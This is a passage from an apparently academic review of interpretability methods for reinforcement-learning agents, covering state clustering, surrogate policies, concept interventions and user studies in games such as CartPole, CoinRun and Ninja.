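In return, a tree that also records values can reveal an agent's weaknesses. For a Lunar Lander agent, the designers used a tree with 450 leaves, trained on 100,000 observations. Its values showed that the agent did better when it approached from the left, although the task is symmetrical. In simulations, the craft took wider paths from the right and sometimes missed the landing zone, so it had to shuffle along the ground. A tree fitted only to actions would not record this difference in value. However, the designers found the difference by studying plots and did not test whether other people could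 find it.

### One action for each group of values

Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, ran a test that bears more directly on grouping by value. They clustered the same agents' states in different ways, gave each cluster the action that the agent favoured there on average, and then played using those actions. Their own method avoids values because "we lack an intuitive understanding of" them. It also avoids actions, because explaining an agent's action by membership of a group defined by that action would be circular.

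ASAP groups states by *attention*, a number between 0 and 1 for each feature that indicates how much the agent's choice depends on it. A network assigns each state to a cluster, and all members of a cluster share the same attention values, g. To check them, the method mixes the state with a baseline, the state at the start of the game:

$$\hat s=g\odot s+(1-g)\odot s_{\text{start}}$$

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each feature by its own attention value. A feature with attention 1 keeps its real value, and one with attention 0 gets its starting value. Training adjusts the clusters and attention values so that the agent acts much the same on the mixed state as on the real one, while using as few features as possible.

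The table gives the average reward over 100 games for the agent and for five kinds of grouping.

| Task (clusters) | Agent | ASAP | Hidden features | Shapley values | State description | State values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (5) | −114 | −133 | −114 | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| CartPole (5) | 500 | 500 | 201 | 50 | 44 | 9 |
| Acrobot (10) | −73 | −96 | −89 | −413 | −500 | −500 |
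| Flappy Bird (11) | 480 | 458 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Swimmer (10) | 306 | 338 | 310 | 310 | 51 | 14 |

Grouping by value alone gives the lowest reward, or ties for it, in every task, as expected from the theory. In CartPole, a pole leaning slightly left and one leaning slightly right can have the same value, but the agent has to push the cart in opposite directions. A cluster containing both can have only one action, so the pole falls after about nine steps.

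Six of the seven groupings in the full comparison scored exactly 2.10 in Flappy Bird, which suggests that their surrogates never flapped. Flaps are rare, so "do nothing" can easily have the highest average in every cluster.

The comparison favours ASAP in two ways. Its training includes a term for matching the agent's actions, whereas k-means produced the other clusters without one. The researchers also chose the number of clusters by inspecting repeated runs for the properties they wanted. Moreover, hardly anyone proposes grouping by value alone. APG Gen splits by action first, and CAPS also uses the action and the state's description. The test shows that value can't replace that information, but value may still add to it.

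Bekkemoen and Langseth also calculated silhouette scores, using the distances between states to check whether each cluster contained similar states. In CartPole, clusters of Shapley values scored 0.134 and ASAP's clusters scored 0.127, although the Shapley clusters earned 50 points in the game and ASAP's earned 500. All of ASAP's silhouette scores were below 0.25, so by this measure its clusters overlap considerably.

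The claim that people lack an intuition for values is plausible, but the study didn't test it. It probably depends on the game, since a 90 per cent chance of finishing is easy to understand, whereas a discounted total of −29.4 isn't. Attention can also be misread. In one Mountain Car cluster, both features have an attention of 0, which means only that the agent acts there as it would at the start, though it could look as if the agent ignores its position and speed. The researchers consider their explanations currently unsuitable for non-experts and leave user studies to future work.

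### Clusters as a step towards a formula

The results for Shapley values are weak, yet SILVER, which also clusters them, reports perfect scores in CartPole. The methods differ after the clustering step. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, make one cluster per action and look for *boundary points*, recorded states whose Shapley values are about equally far from two cluster centres. They then fit a linear formula to these states and use it as the policy.

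For a DQN in CartPole, the formula is

$$f=-0.5x-0.687\dot x-1.09\theta-\dot\theta-0.018$$

where x is the cart's position, θ the pole's angle, and a dot marks a speed. The surrogate pushes left if f is positive and right otherwise. If the pole is leaning and falling to the right, θ and its speed are positive, f tends to be negative, and the cart moves right to catch it. This is far easier to follow than a tree with hundreds of leaves, and the clusters no longer appear in the explanation.

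The surrogates for three agents all earned the maximum of 500 in ten episodes of CartPole. In Mountain Car, two of the three earned more than the original agents. The surrogates control well, but many balancing rules can keep a pole up for 500 steps, so a perfect score doesn't show that the formula describes a particular agent.

SILVER with RL-guided labelling is much less convincing when there are more actions. It finds one boundary point for each pair of clusters, which gives 36 points for the nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man. Because a state can lie near several clusters, the method labels each point with the action the agent would take there. The surrogate learns from these states, which are chosen because the agent seems close to switching between actions. VIPER does nearly the reverse and concentrates on states where a wrong choice would greatly reduce the expected return.

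The explanations also lose their meaning. A network first compresses the screen into 16 unnamed features. One branch of a resulting tree checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, then checks feature 4 and feature 2, and then chooses action 7. The linear surrogate calculates an action number, such as 6.37, and rounds it down to 6. This treats action 6 as lying between actions 5 and 7, although the numbers are only labels, which may help explain why linear regression usually did worst.

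Qian, who also led the work on RL-guided labelling, dropped the clustering in *ReShap*. *ReShap* fits the surrogate to all the recorded states and actions and uses Shapley values only to describe which features matter. One of the paper's Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout the recorded games. Describing it with nine k-means clusters would have been unnecessary, since a single rule that always predicts that action has a fidelity of 100 per cent.

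### Changing the agent to suit the explanation

Another way to get accurate groups is to train the agent so that its states are easier to group. *ATA* (2025) does this for abstract policy graphs. It reports that graphs with larger clusters tended to have higher fidelity, so it trains the agent on abstract states, which encourages larger clusters. It then makes all the states in a cluster share an action, so anyone who knows a state's cluster also knows the action.

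Larger clusters can't be the whole reason for the improvement, because a single cluster containing every state would usually have poor fidelity. They probably help because fewer new states fall close to a boundary, where it is easy to pick the wrong cluster. ATA's fidelity was up to 26.63 per cent higher than that of the best earlier method, and its rewards were competitive. In a user study of ATA, people's predictions became 35.7 per cent more accurate on average. This is more direct evidence of understanding than any fidelity score, but the agents were trained for the purpose. An operator who already has an agent would have to train a new one, and the explanation would describe the new one.

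Behaviour trees are another format, which game designers and roboticists use to organise behaviour as a sequence of conditions and actions. Wan, Liu and colleagues build them from clusters of a Q-learning agent's states in a conference poster, *Unraveling Explainable Reinforcement Learning Using Behavior Tree Structures*. They record the agent's Q-values but run k-means on how the state's features change from one step to the next. A tree for the Atari game Bowling keeps a movement going while the ball is within 10 pixels of the centre line and corrects it up or down otherwise.

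Wan and colleagues compared their trees with a DQN and other tree methods in six tasks and conclude that theirs were better in performance, transparency and trustworthiness. However, the comparison they describe measured only performance. The Bowling tree looks readable, but a high score doesn't show that people trust or understand it.

### Predicting whether a language-model agent will succeed

Researchers have begun to cluster the steps of language-model agents, which work through a task by writing messages and using software tools. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) collected 50 attempts per task from each of three models. The tasks involved customer service, calling software functions and medical diagnosis. A separate network turned the text of each action and each response into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar steps. This represented each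 attempt as a sequence of cluster numbers.

These clusters are based on the meaning of the text, not on a learned value function. But Gill and colleagues colour each cluster by the share of attempts passing through it that succeeded. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, with no discounting, this share is an estimate of the cluster's value.

For each task, Gill and colleagues trained a simple classifier on about 33 attempts and tested it on the rest. They measured accuracy as the chance that the classifier ranks a random success above a random failure, where guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers that used the cluster sequences scored between 0.68 and 0.95. The researchers had removed tasks that a model always passed or always failed, so the classifiers couldn't do well just by recognising an easy task.

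The clusters clearly contain information about success, but a classifier can predict success without them. One that averaged all the steps of an attempt, without clustering them, did better than the best cluster-based classifier in five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The order of the clusters usually mattered little. Classifiers that only counted which clusters appeared did about as well as those that used short sequences of clusters, except for one model on the function-calling tasks. This is a reason to be cautious about reading the diagrams as showing how one step leads to the next.

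Gill and colleagues' main system, Precog-RM, does not use clusters and had the best score in seven of the nine combinations. They used it to stop training attempts early once the result seemed clear, which does not require anyone to understand the prediction. Stopping early cut computation by up to 47.3 per cent with little change in the final success rate.

The classifier can learn that cluster 14 often precedes failure without knowing what its steps have in common. A person would need a name for the cluster, would have to recognise it in a new attempt, and could remember only a few such patterns. Someone who knows customer service might predict just as well by reading the messages. If the classifiers had failed, people who saw only the cluster numbers would probably have failed too. But the classifiers' success doesn't show whether people would predict better with the clusters than with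 the transcript alone.

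## Experiments that test whether the agent uses the concepts

The clusters that helped predict whether a language-model agent would succeed came from a separate network, so the agent can't have used them. An agent may not use groups based on its own values either. Many agents, including the one in the CoinRun study, calculate V and their choice of action as separate outputs of one network. V guides training, but deleting that output afterwards wouldn't change how the agent acts. A cluster of states with similar V can therefore match the agent's behaviour without helping to produce it.

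Even a grouping by action can be misleading. Suppose a network controls the corridor agent, and the coin is always on square 4. The groups "coin to the right" and "coin to the left" predict every move, but the network might be using only the agent's square number, going right below 4 and left above it. Both rules give the same moves, so watching more of these games can't show which one the network uses. To find out, we can put the coin on square 6 and the agent on square 5. The agent will go right if it responds to the coin and left if it has memorised the square numbers.

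This is an intervention on the input, like the test in which Zhang and colleagues removed a carrot from the game Jumper. Researchers can also change a feature inside the network, or overwrite a concept if the network stores it in a known place. The results need careful interpretation, because the agent has never seen a coin on square 6 and might behave oddly for that reason alone. If its behaviour doesn't change, the network may have another way of detecting the same thing.

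Researchers can't test most of the groupings described so far by switching them off, because a k-means cluster usually has no counterpart in the network. They have instead tested single features found in a trained agent and named afterwards, and concepts named first and then built into the agent.

### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

The CoinRun study, from 2020, looked for features in a trained network. The researchers first scored how much each feature in the third convolutional layer contributed to V at each place on the screen. If F is the part of the network that calculates V from that layer's numbers, x, the scores are

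$$x\odot\int_0^1\nabla F(\alpha x)\,d\alpha$$

The gradient, ∇F, measures how much V changes when each number changes slightly. The integral averages this gradient as all the numbers in the layer rise together from zero to their actual values. If F were 2x₁ − 3x₂ and the numbers were 4 and 1, the scores would be 8 and −3. The scores always add up to V minus the value of F when every number is zero. A coin usually gets a positive score and a buzzsaw a negative one.

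This gives 32 scores for every place on the screen, one for each channel of the layer. To reduce them to a few features, the researchers used *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which approximates a large table of numbers, X, as the product of two smaller ones:

$$X\approx WH,\quad\text{with no negative numbers in } W \text{ or } H$$

Each row of H is a pattern across the channels, and W records how strongly each pattern appears at each place. For example, the rows (2, 4, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (1, 2, 3) can all be built from just two patterns, (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The third row is the first pattern plus three times the second. K-means would have to assign that row to a single cluster, but the factorisation can record both patterns. Because the scores can be negative, the researchers put the positive and negative parts in separate rows.

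Most of the resulting features were close to a single channel, so the method mainly picked out the channels that mattered most to V. The researchers then looked at the parts of the screen where each feature was strongest and named the feature accordingly, for example "coin", "buzzsaw" or "enemy moving left".

Scores like these don't prove what a feature does. Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If V needs to rise by 2 percentage points when they come into view, the network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 points for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. V would be the same, but in the second case the wall would look like a bad sign.

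So the researchers edited the network. If v is the pattern for a feature, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

where I is the matrix that changes nothing. This removes the part of the signal that points along v and leaves the rest alone. They then ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had crashed into when it failed.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
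|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent crash into buzzsaws about 34 times as often, with no increase in other failures. This is strong evidence that the agent uses the feature and that the researchers named it correctly. The second edit was slightly less precise, since crashes into right-moving enemies also rose about eightfold, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

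The last row shows that the network doesn't rely only on the buzzsaw feature to detect buzzsaws. Making buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by about 32 percentage points, but removing the feature raised it by only about 12. A person who learned only about this feature would wrongly expect the agent to be unable to detect buzzsaws once the feature was removed.

The researchers found these features through V, but the edits also changed what the agent did. That was not guaranteed, because a feature can affect V at a moment when it makes no difference to the action. In one frame, for example, the network misidentified the agent's own crouching figure as a buzzsaw and V fell from 94 to 85 per cent, but the error was too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

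*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) uses concepts to distil a policy, which means training a surrogate to copy it. Switching off a concept in the surrogate tests only the surrogate, because the original agent may choose its actions in another way. To test the original, researchers have to change its own network or its input. Comparing the two models' actions or rewards only measures how good a copy the surrogate is, and doesn't intervene on either model.

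### Overriding concepts in a game of tag

In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) chose the concepts before training. Their agents play tag in two equal teams. The attackers follow fixed strategies to reach a goal, and the defenders learn to stop them. A defender can remove an attacker from the game by tagging it when it is close and straight ahead.

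| Concept | What it records |
|---|---|
| Range | whether an attacker is close enough to tag |
| Strategy | whether the attackers are coming along the left, along the right or moving at random |
| Target | which attacker to pursue |
| Orientation | the angle to each attacker |
| Position | the distance to each attacker |

The defender's network predicts these values from its observations and uses the predictions to choose an action. A program supplies the true values during training, which penalises the network for wrong predictions as well as for bad play. In the "hard" version, the action depends only on the concepts. The "soft" version has only the concepts Range, Strategy and Target, but adds unlabelled numbers that can carry other information.

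The hard version has to use its concept layer, but it could still ignore some of the concepts or use them in unexpected ways. To test this, Zabounidis and colleagues set individual concepts to particular values in simulated games. When they set Strategy to "left" or "right", the defenders moved to that side to intercept the attackers. When they set Range to "close enough", the defenders tried to tag much more often. Forcing two defenders to pursue the same target lowered their win rate. In the first two tests, the behaviour changed in the way the concept's name suggests, which is better evidence that the names are accurate than a change in the win rate alone.

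They also corrected the network's mistakes. At every step, a program replaced wrong predictions with the true values.

| Game | Hard | Hard, corrected | Soft | Soft, corrected | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 83% | 84% | 51% | 55% | 19% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 74% | 80% | 55% | 57% | 16% |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 78% | 86% | 32% | 40% | 31% |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 25% | 95% | 10% | 0% | 35% |

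The corrections made little difference in the smallest simulated game, where most predictions were already good. On real robots, which move differently from the simulated ones, the average squared error for Orientation rose from 0.10 to 3.48. Correcting the concepts there raised the hard version's wins from 5 to 19 out of 20 games. Evidently, the part of the network that turns concepts into actions still worked, and the fault lay in the part that predicts the concepts. This test is useful for finding a fault, but it can't be run on a network without named concepts.

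Correcting the soft version didn't help on the robots. Zabounidis and colleagues point out that this version has no Orientation or Position concept to correct. Any errors in its unlabelled numbers remain.

Correcting only some of the concepts could also make the agent play worse. On the robots, correcting only Orientation and Position gave a win rate of 80 per cent, but correcting Range and Target as well reduced it to 60. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in Strategy, which increased with the extra corrections. The samples are small, so chance may account for some of the difference. Still, a person who corrects one mistake can't assume that the agent will play better.

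The agent with no concepts won more often on the robots than either uncorrected version. Its win rate alone would not have shown that it had learned to drive in circles while constantly trying to tag, whatever the attackers did.

### Choosing concepts that separate decisions

People who build concepts into an agent have to decide which ones to include. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* automates the choice by treating a set of yes-or-no concepts as a state abstraction, in which two states share a group if every concept has the same answer in both. Its method, decision-relevant selection (DRS), works as follows:

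1. Start with a list of candidate concepts, written by people or a language model, and an ordinary trained agent.
2. Estimate the agent's Q-values and record which action it takes in each state.
3. For every pair of states, calculate the largest difference in Q for any action.
4. Choose a limited number of concepts so that the differences between states left in the same group add up to as little as possible. The chosen concepts must also separate at least 75 per cent of the pairs in which the agent acts differently. If no set can do this, lower the requirement.
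5. Train a new agent that chooses its actions from these concepts.

The four states from the theory section show why the 75 per cent rule matters. Suppose DRS may choose only one concept. Concept A is true only in s2, where the agent goes right, and concept B is true only in s3, which has a lower value than the others. The remaining differences add up to 18.6 (5 + 5.8 + 7.8) with A and 17.8 (6 + 5.8 + 6) with B, so without the rule DRS would choose B. That would produce the same groups as clustering by V and leave s1 and s2 together although they need opposite actions. The rule excludes B because it separates only one of the three pairs of states with different actions, so DRS chooses A.

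B also has the better bound on lost reward, because its largest remaining difference is 6, compared with 7.8 for A. The proof that DRS finds the best bound applies to a version that omits the 75 per cent rule and constrains the order in which the method separates pairs. The researchers dropped that constraint because results in CartPole were worse with it. The version they tested is therefore more sensible than the one with the guarantee, at least in this example.

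They tested DRS in CartPole, MiniGrid, the Atari games Pong and Boxing, and a simulation of insulin dosing. In each task, DRS chose a quarter of the candidate concepts. When the new agent received the true answer for every concept, it earned more reward with DRS's choices than with those of random selection or two simple ranking methods in every task except Pong. The lead over the best alternative was 159 per cent in CartPole, 44 per cent in insulin dosing, 28 per cent in MiniGrid and 5 per cent in Boxing. In MiniGrid, DRS chose an average of three of the four concepts for the direction the agent is facing, while the ranking methods chose none. Direction matters in MiniGrid because the agent has to turn before it can move a different way.

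The researchers then simulated a user who corrects a random half of the concepts. They undertrained most of the networks that predict the concepts so there would be mistakes to correct. After correction, DRS led the alternatives by 87 per cent in MiniGrid and 40 per cent in CartPole, but by only 4 per cent in Pong and 0.5 per cent in Boxing. In CartPole, the corrections improved the DRS agent's reward by only 7 per cent, so most of its lead came from having better concepts before correction.

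When a network predicts the concepts, the new agent receives the network's unrounded scores instead of yes-or-no answers. A score for "the ball is moving left" could therefore also carry information about how fast the ball is moving. Because of this problem, which researchers call leakage, a person who sees only the yes-or-no answers may not see everything the agent uses.

DRS also matched a list of 112 concepts that people had chosen from 312 for identifying birds in photographs. This is weak evidence for the method, because simply picking the concepts whose answers varied most gave the same list. As with ATA, the concepts describe a newly trained agent, not the original one.

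### Concepts that form during training

An older approach lets the agent's program form the concepts. In *Concept-Aware Feature Extraction for Knowledge Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Winder and desJardins claimed that such concepts provide "an interpretable, semantic explanation of an agent's decisions". Their program describes a scene as objects with attributes and forms a concept for each set of objects that share attributes, such as "red" or "green traffic light". It estimates Q for an action by adding one learned weight for each concept present.

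In a simple driving task, the largest weight linked "go" with a green traffic light and the lowest linked "go" with a red one, as a person would hope. The concepts affect the agent's choices by design, since changing a weight changes Q. But the explanation quickly becomes long. In a task where the agent sorts two coloured blocks into closets, each state contained about 40 concepts, so with five possible actions, a full account of one decision would involve about 200 weights.

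Winder and desJardins found that the concepts helped agents learn a harder version of the same task. They didn't change a concept to see how the agent would respond, or ask anyone to use the explanations. An easy test would have been to recolour the surrounding cars and check whether the agent still obeyed the light.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, did intervene on concepts that formed without labels. Their method, ELV, trains teams of agents that each see only part of a battle in StarCraft II. Each agent's network has 16 slots for concepts. For each slot, it calculates one list of numbers for "present", c⁺, another for "absent", c⁻, and a probability, p, that the concept is present. It then mixes them:

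$$c=p\,c^{+}+(1-p)\,c^{-}$$

The network calculates its Q-values from the 16 mixtures. Another part of the network learns to reconstruct the agent's observations from the same mixtures, and Sun and colleagues use it to name the slots. They measure how much the reconstruction of each item, such as an enemy or a teammate, changes when a slot changes slightly. An algorithm then matches each item to a different slot so that the total change across the matched pairs is as large as possible.

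This procedure always produces names, even when a slot barely responds to its item. Suppose slot A scores 5 for enemy 1 and 4 for enemy 2, while slot B scores 1 for each. The best total, 6, comes from naming A "enemy 1" and B "enemy 2", although A is four times as sensitive to enemy 2 as B is. The names also reflect how the slots help to reconstruct the observation, but the agent may use the slots for something else.

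In a battle of three agents against five enemies of one type, 11 of the 16 slots received names. Sun and colleagues fixed p for one slot at a time and played ten games with each setting. With p left unchanged, the agents won every game. The table gives some of the results.

| Name of the slot | Games won with p = 0 | Games won with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| The agent's own state | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
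| Enemy 1 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Movement | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Enemy 2 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Enemy 5 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Teammate 2 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The largest effects can't plausibly be chance, so the agents do depend on some of these slots. But one lost game in ten is hardly any evidence that an agent depends on a slot. A small effect doesn't show that a slot is unimportant either. Even with p fixed, c⁺ and c⁻ still change with what the agent has observed, so the slot can still carry information.

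The test is much weaker evidence that the slots' names are accurate. If the slot called "enemy 3" really tracks that enemy, holding it constant should change how the agents treat enemy 3 in particular. Sun and colleagues report only how often the agents won, which many kinds of damage to a network would reduce. The agents also relied heavily on the slot for one enemy but barely needed the slot for another of the same type, which is puzzling, though the enemies' positions in the battle might explain it.

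There is some further support for the name of one slot, "enemy 1". Its activity fell as that enemy moved away, rose when the enemy came back and dropped sharply when the enemy died. However, this evidence comes from a single game and did not involve any intervention.

### What a person would have to do

In the tag and DRS experiments, programs that already knew the concepts' true values made the corrections. A person would first have to notice that a concept was wrong, then know the right value and enter it in time. In the tag game, this could mean correcting several concepts for each robot at every step. A win rate of 95 per cent with perfect corrections is therefore an upper estimate of what a human operator could achieve, and perhaps much too high.

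Researchers can do this kind of work more slowly, between games. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes agents that pass their decisions through layers of named concepts. This design helped the researchers find and correct an undesirable shortcut in Pong. That is a practical benefit, but the researchers had designed the concepts and knew how the agent worked.

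An intervention can show that a concept affects an agent's behaviour, and the best ones also show that its name is right. Neither result shows whether the concept helps someone who didn't build the agent. The tag game would suit a test in which people predict where the defenders will go next. One group could only watch the defenders, and another could also see the values of Strategy, Range and Target. Zabounidis and colleagues showed that changing Strategy moves the defenders, so the second group would have accurate information. They might still predict no better, because anyone watching can already see which side the attackers are coming from.

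## Viewers' ratings of clusters learned during training

Researchers who choose concepts before training know what each one is supposed to mean, but when clusters form during training, someone has to work out afterwards what their members have in common, and other people may not see it. In *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2025) asked viewers whether they saw what the members of a cluster had in common. The agents played games from Procgen, a collection that generates a new level for each attempt, and a module that the researchers built into the agent's network produced the clusters.

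### How the module works

The agents learn with PPO. Their network turns each screen into a list of features, and calculates both V and the choice of action from that list. Zhang and colleagues insert their module between the features and the action:

1. A small extra network compresses the features to two numbers, z. Its training rewards it for preserving distances, so states with similar features should land close together and states with very different features far apart.
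2. The module compares z with eight centres, e₁ to e₈, and assigns the state to the nearest one. It learns where to put the centres while the agent is learning to play.
3. The module combines the number of the cluster with the original features, and the agent chooses its action from the combination.

In symbols, the cluster of state s is

$$k(s)=\arg\min_{j}\lVert z(s)-e_j\rVert$$

where "arg min" means the centre with the smallest distance. A control factor keeps the cluster number from interfering early in training and gives it more influence later.

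The module groups the features that the policy and the value estimate share, not the values themselves. Two CoinRun scenes with the same V can therefore end up in different clusters, for example when one is safe but far from the coin and the other is dangerous but right beside it. V still influences the clusters somewhat, though indirectly, because training shapes the features to predict V as well as to choose actions. If a designer changed the rewards so that V rose in some states without affecting the best action, the features could change, which could change the clusters.

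A flat map, which gives each state only two coordinates, can't always preserve the distances between states. At most three points on it can all be equally far from one another, so if the features put four states at equal distances, the map has to distort some of those distances. The module draws its clusters on this map, so any distortion can put a state in the wrong group.

### Did the module find the clusters or make them?

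The abstract presents the module as a way to "reveal semantic clustering properties" in deep reinforcement learning, meaning that networks group inputs with similar meanings. But the module takes part in training, so it may create some of the structure it displays.

Step 2 is a form of vector quantisation, a technique that replaces each point with its nearest centre. In its standard form, training moves the centres and the points towards each other. Suppose the points lie evenly between 0 and 1, with centres at 0.25 and 0.75. If every point moves halfway to its centre, no points remain between 0.375 and 0.625, and a map of the result shows two separate clusters even though the original points had none. The requirement to preserve distances works against this only if the features themselves stay spread out.

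This would fit the difference between the CoinRun maps, which showed clear clusters for the agent trained with the module but not for the ordinary agent. As with ATA, the clusters describe an agent that was trained to form them.

The module has an advantage over clustering after training. Its policy receives the cluster number as an input, whereas a k-means cluster usually has no counterpart in the network. However, the policy may not use the number, because it is calculated from features the policy also receives and so adds no information.

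Zhang and colleagues found that agents with the module scored about as well as ordinary PPO agents, and that changing the number of clusters did not reduce performance. These results suggest that the module does not harm the agent, but they would also be expected if the policy ignored the cluster number. Researchers could test this directly by overwriting the cluster number during a game, leaving the features alone, and checking whether the agent's moves change, much as Zabounidis and colleagues overwrote Strategy in the game of tag.

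### A map that stays the same

Zahavy and colleagues drew their Atari maps with t-SNE, which Zhang and colleagues criticise as hard to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues drew maps with both t-SNE and the module, then halved the number of states and changed the random seed. The t-SNE maps were fragmented and changed with the sample and the seed, while the module's maps kept well-separated, stable clusters.

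Much of this difference follows from how the two methods work. T-SNE positions all the points jointly, so each point's position depends on which others are in the sample and on where they all start. The module's compression network is a fixed function once training ends, so it puts a given state in the same place whether the analyst plots a thousand states or ten thousand.

The module has a practical advantage over standard t-SNE because it can assign a cluster to every frame of a new game as the agent plays it. Standard t-SNE has no rule for placing a new state on an existing map. People can't learn to recognise a group in new states if the group changes each time someone draws the map.

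Stability doesn't make the clusters meaningful, though. A map that sorted states by how far the agent had moved to the right would also be perfectly stable. Nor does stability show that another agent trained on the same game would learn the same eight clusters. The trained agents that Zhang and colleagues supply with their code, for Ninja, FruitBot and Jumper, all come from one training seed, so someone exploring those maps sees only one agent per game. A label for that agent's cluster 3 may not describe any cluster in another agent.

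### Eight clusters in Ninja

In Ninja, the agent jumps from ledge to ledge towards a mushroom at the right end of the level. It can hold a jump to go higher, and it can throw stars to clear bombs. Zhang and colleagues watched clips from each cluster and described them as follows, in paraphrase.

| Cluster | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0 | crosses the first platform, then jumps high to reach a higher ledge |
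| 1 | makes small jumps in the middle of the scene |
| 2 | walks from the far left to where cluster 0 begins, or, if no higher ledge follows, crosses the first platform and gets ready to jump to the next one |
| 3 | walks along a ledge and gets ready to jump to a higher one |
| 4 | has jumped so high that it can no longer see the ledge below |
| 5 | walks along a ledge and gets ready to jump to one at the same height or lower |
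| 6 | jumps high with the ledge below still in sight |
| 7 | moves to the right-hand edge and touches the mushroom |

Some of these distinctions could help a person follow the agent. Clusters 3 and 5 both show it walking along a ledge, but they differ in the jump that comes next. Clusters 4 and 6 both show a high jump and differ only in what is visible on the screen, so a person might well call them one skill. The difference could still matter to the agent, which has less information when it can't see where it might land, but the clips alone don't show whether it does.

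The researchers acknowledge that cluster 2 covers two behaviours. Someone who knows only that the agent is in cluster 2 can't tell whether a high jump comes next, because that depends on whether there is a higher ledge ahead. This also matters for the ratings, because a clip can more easily match a description that joins two behaviours with "or" than a description of just one.

None of the descriptions mentions a bomb or a throwing star. Perhaps the agent rarely needs to throw a star, or perhaps the clusters mix scenes with and without bombs. Either way, a person who had learned all eight descriptions would not know what the agent does when a bomb, one of the few dangers in the game, blocks its path.

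Zhang and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the clusters correspond to behaviour. Successive frames within a cluster form coherent sequences, and the same clusters matched the same kinds of behaviour in three episodes of Ninja. The sequences are weak evidence because successive frames look alike, so almost any smooth mapping would keep them together. The agreement between episodes is better evidence because the levels differ. The researchers make a similar point about earlier work on Atari, where the scene hardly changes and similar pixels can be mistaken for similar meaning.

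The analyst chooses the number of clusters, and the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that eight isn't a natural choice for Ninja. They built a viewer that shows a point's frame when the cursor moves over it, and it revealed smaller groups inside the clusters. Comparing rewards doesn't identify a best number either, because agents with more or fewer clusters played about equally well.

### Taking away the carrot

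Editing the image is another way to check a label. In the game Jumper, for example, the player is a rabbit whose only reward comes from finding and reaching a carrot. If a cluster contains many scenes with a carrot nearby, a viewer will naturally describe it as "approaching the carrot". The network might instead be grouping those scenes by the shape of the ledges or the position of the rabbit. Removing only the carrot from the image would help to tell these possibilities apart.

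An edit like this can test a label in a way that watching more clips can't. If removing the carrot moves a state to another cluster, the grouping depends on the carrot itself. To check whether the agent's choice of action also depends on the carrot, the analyst has to compare the agent's actions before and after the edit.

If a state stayed in its cluster after the carrot was removed, the result would be harder to interpret. Jumper's screen normally includes a small compass that shows the carrot's direction and distance, so an agent that relied on the compass could keep heading for a carrot that was no longer in the picture. Removing the carrot alone, the compass alone and then both would test whether the compass explains the result. In Ninja, a similar edit could raise or lower the next ledge to see whether a state moves between clusters 3 and 5.

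### What the viewers agreed with

Zhang and colleagues showed people clips already sorted into clusters, each cluster with the researchers' description. The viewers rated three statements on a scale from 1 to 5: that the clips in a cluster showed the same skill, that they matched the description, and that the clusters helped the viewer understand the agent's decisions. The mean scores ranged from about 4.1 to 4.5.

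These scores are high. The viewers mostly agreed that the clips belonged together and that the descriptions fitted, so the researchers were not the only ones who could see the patterns. By contrast, when Zahavy and colleagues named the clusters in their Atari maps, nobody outside the project checked the names.

The differences between the scores mean much less. If a third of the viewers consistently gave a 5 instead of a 4, the mean would rise by 0.33, which is most of the gap between the lowest and highest scores. All three statements were also favourable to the method, and people tend to agree with questionnaire statements.

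A larger problem is that the viewers had no other grouping to compare the clusters with. Levels in Ninja run from left to right, so an analyst could cut each game into eight equal stretches of time and give them labels such as "sets off from the left", "jumps between ledges in the middle" and "reaches the mushroom". Clips from the same stretch would look fairly similar and fit their label, even though this division uses nothing from inside the network. Viewers might rate it 3 or 4.3, and without that figure we can't tell how much of the agreement is due to the module.

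Agreement that a cluster's clips show the same skill also doesn't show that different clusters contain different skills. Clusters 4 and 6 could both get top ratings because each contains only high jumps. If an algorithm randomly split each of the eight clusters in two, the 16 halves would look as uniform as the originals, and viewers would have twice as many clusters to learn for no benefit. Asking people to sort unlabelled clips into the eight clusters would expose this redundancy, with guessing expected to be right about one time in eight.

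Checking a description is much easier than coming up with one. "The agent moves to the right" would match most clips in Ninja, so it would not help anyone tell the clusters apart. To test the names properly, researchers could ask one group of people to describe the clips without seeing the existing descriptions, then see whether a second group could match the new descriptions to the correct clusters.

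The statement about understanding the agent's decisions comes closest to the claim that clusters make a policy interpretable, but it measures whether viewers felt they understood. They didn't have to predict what the agent would do next, so a viewer who understood the policy and one who only thought so could both choose 5. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with heatmaps, people's ratings matched their accuracy only when the explanations contained no errors.

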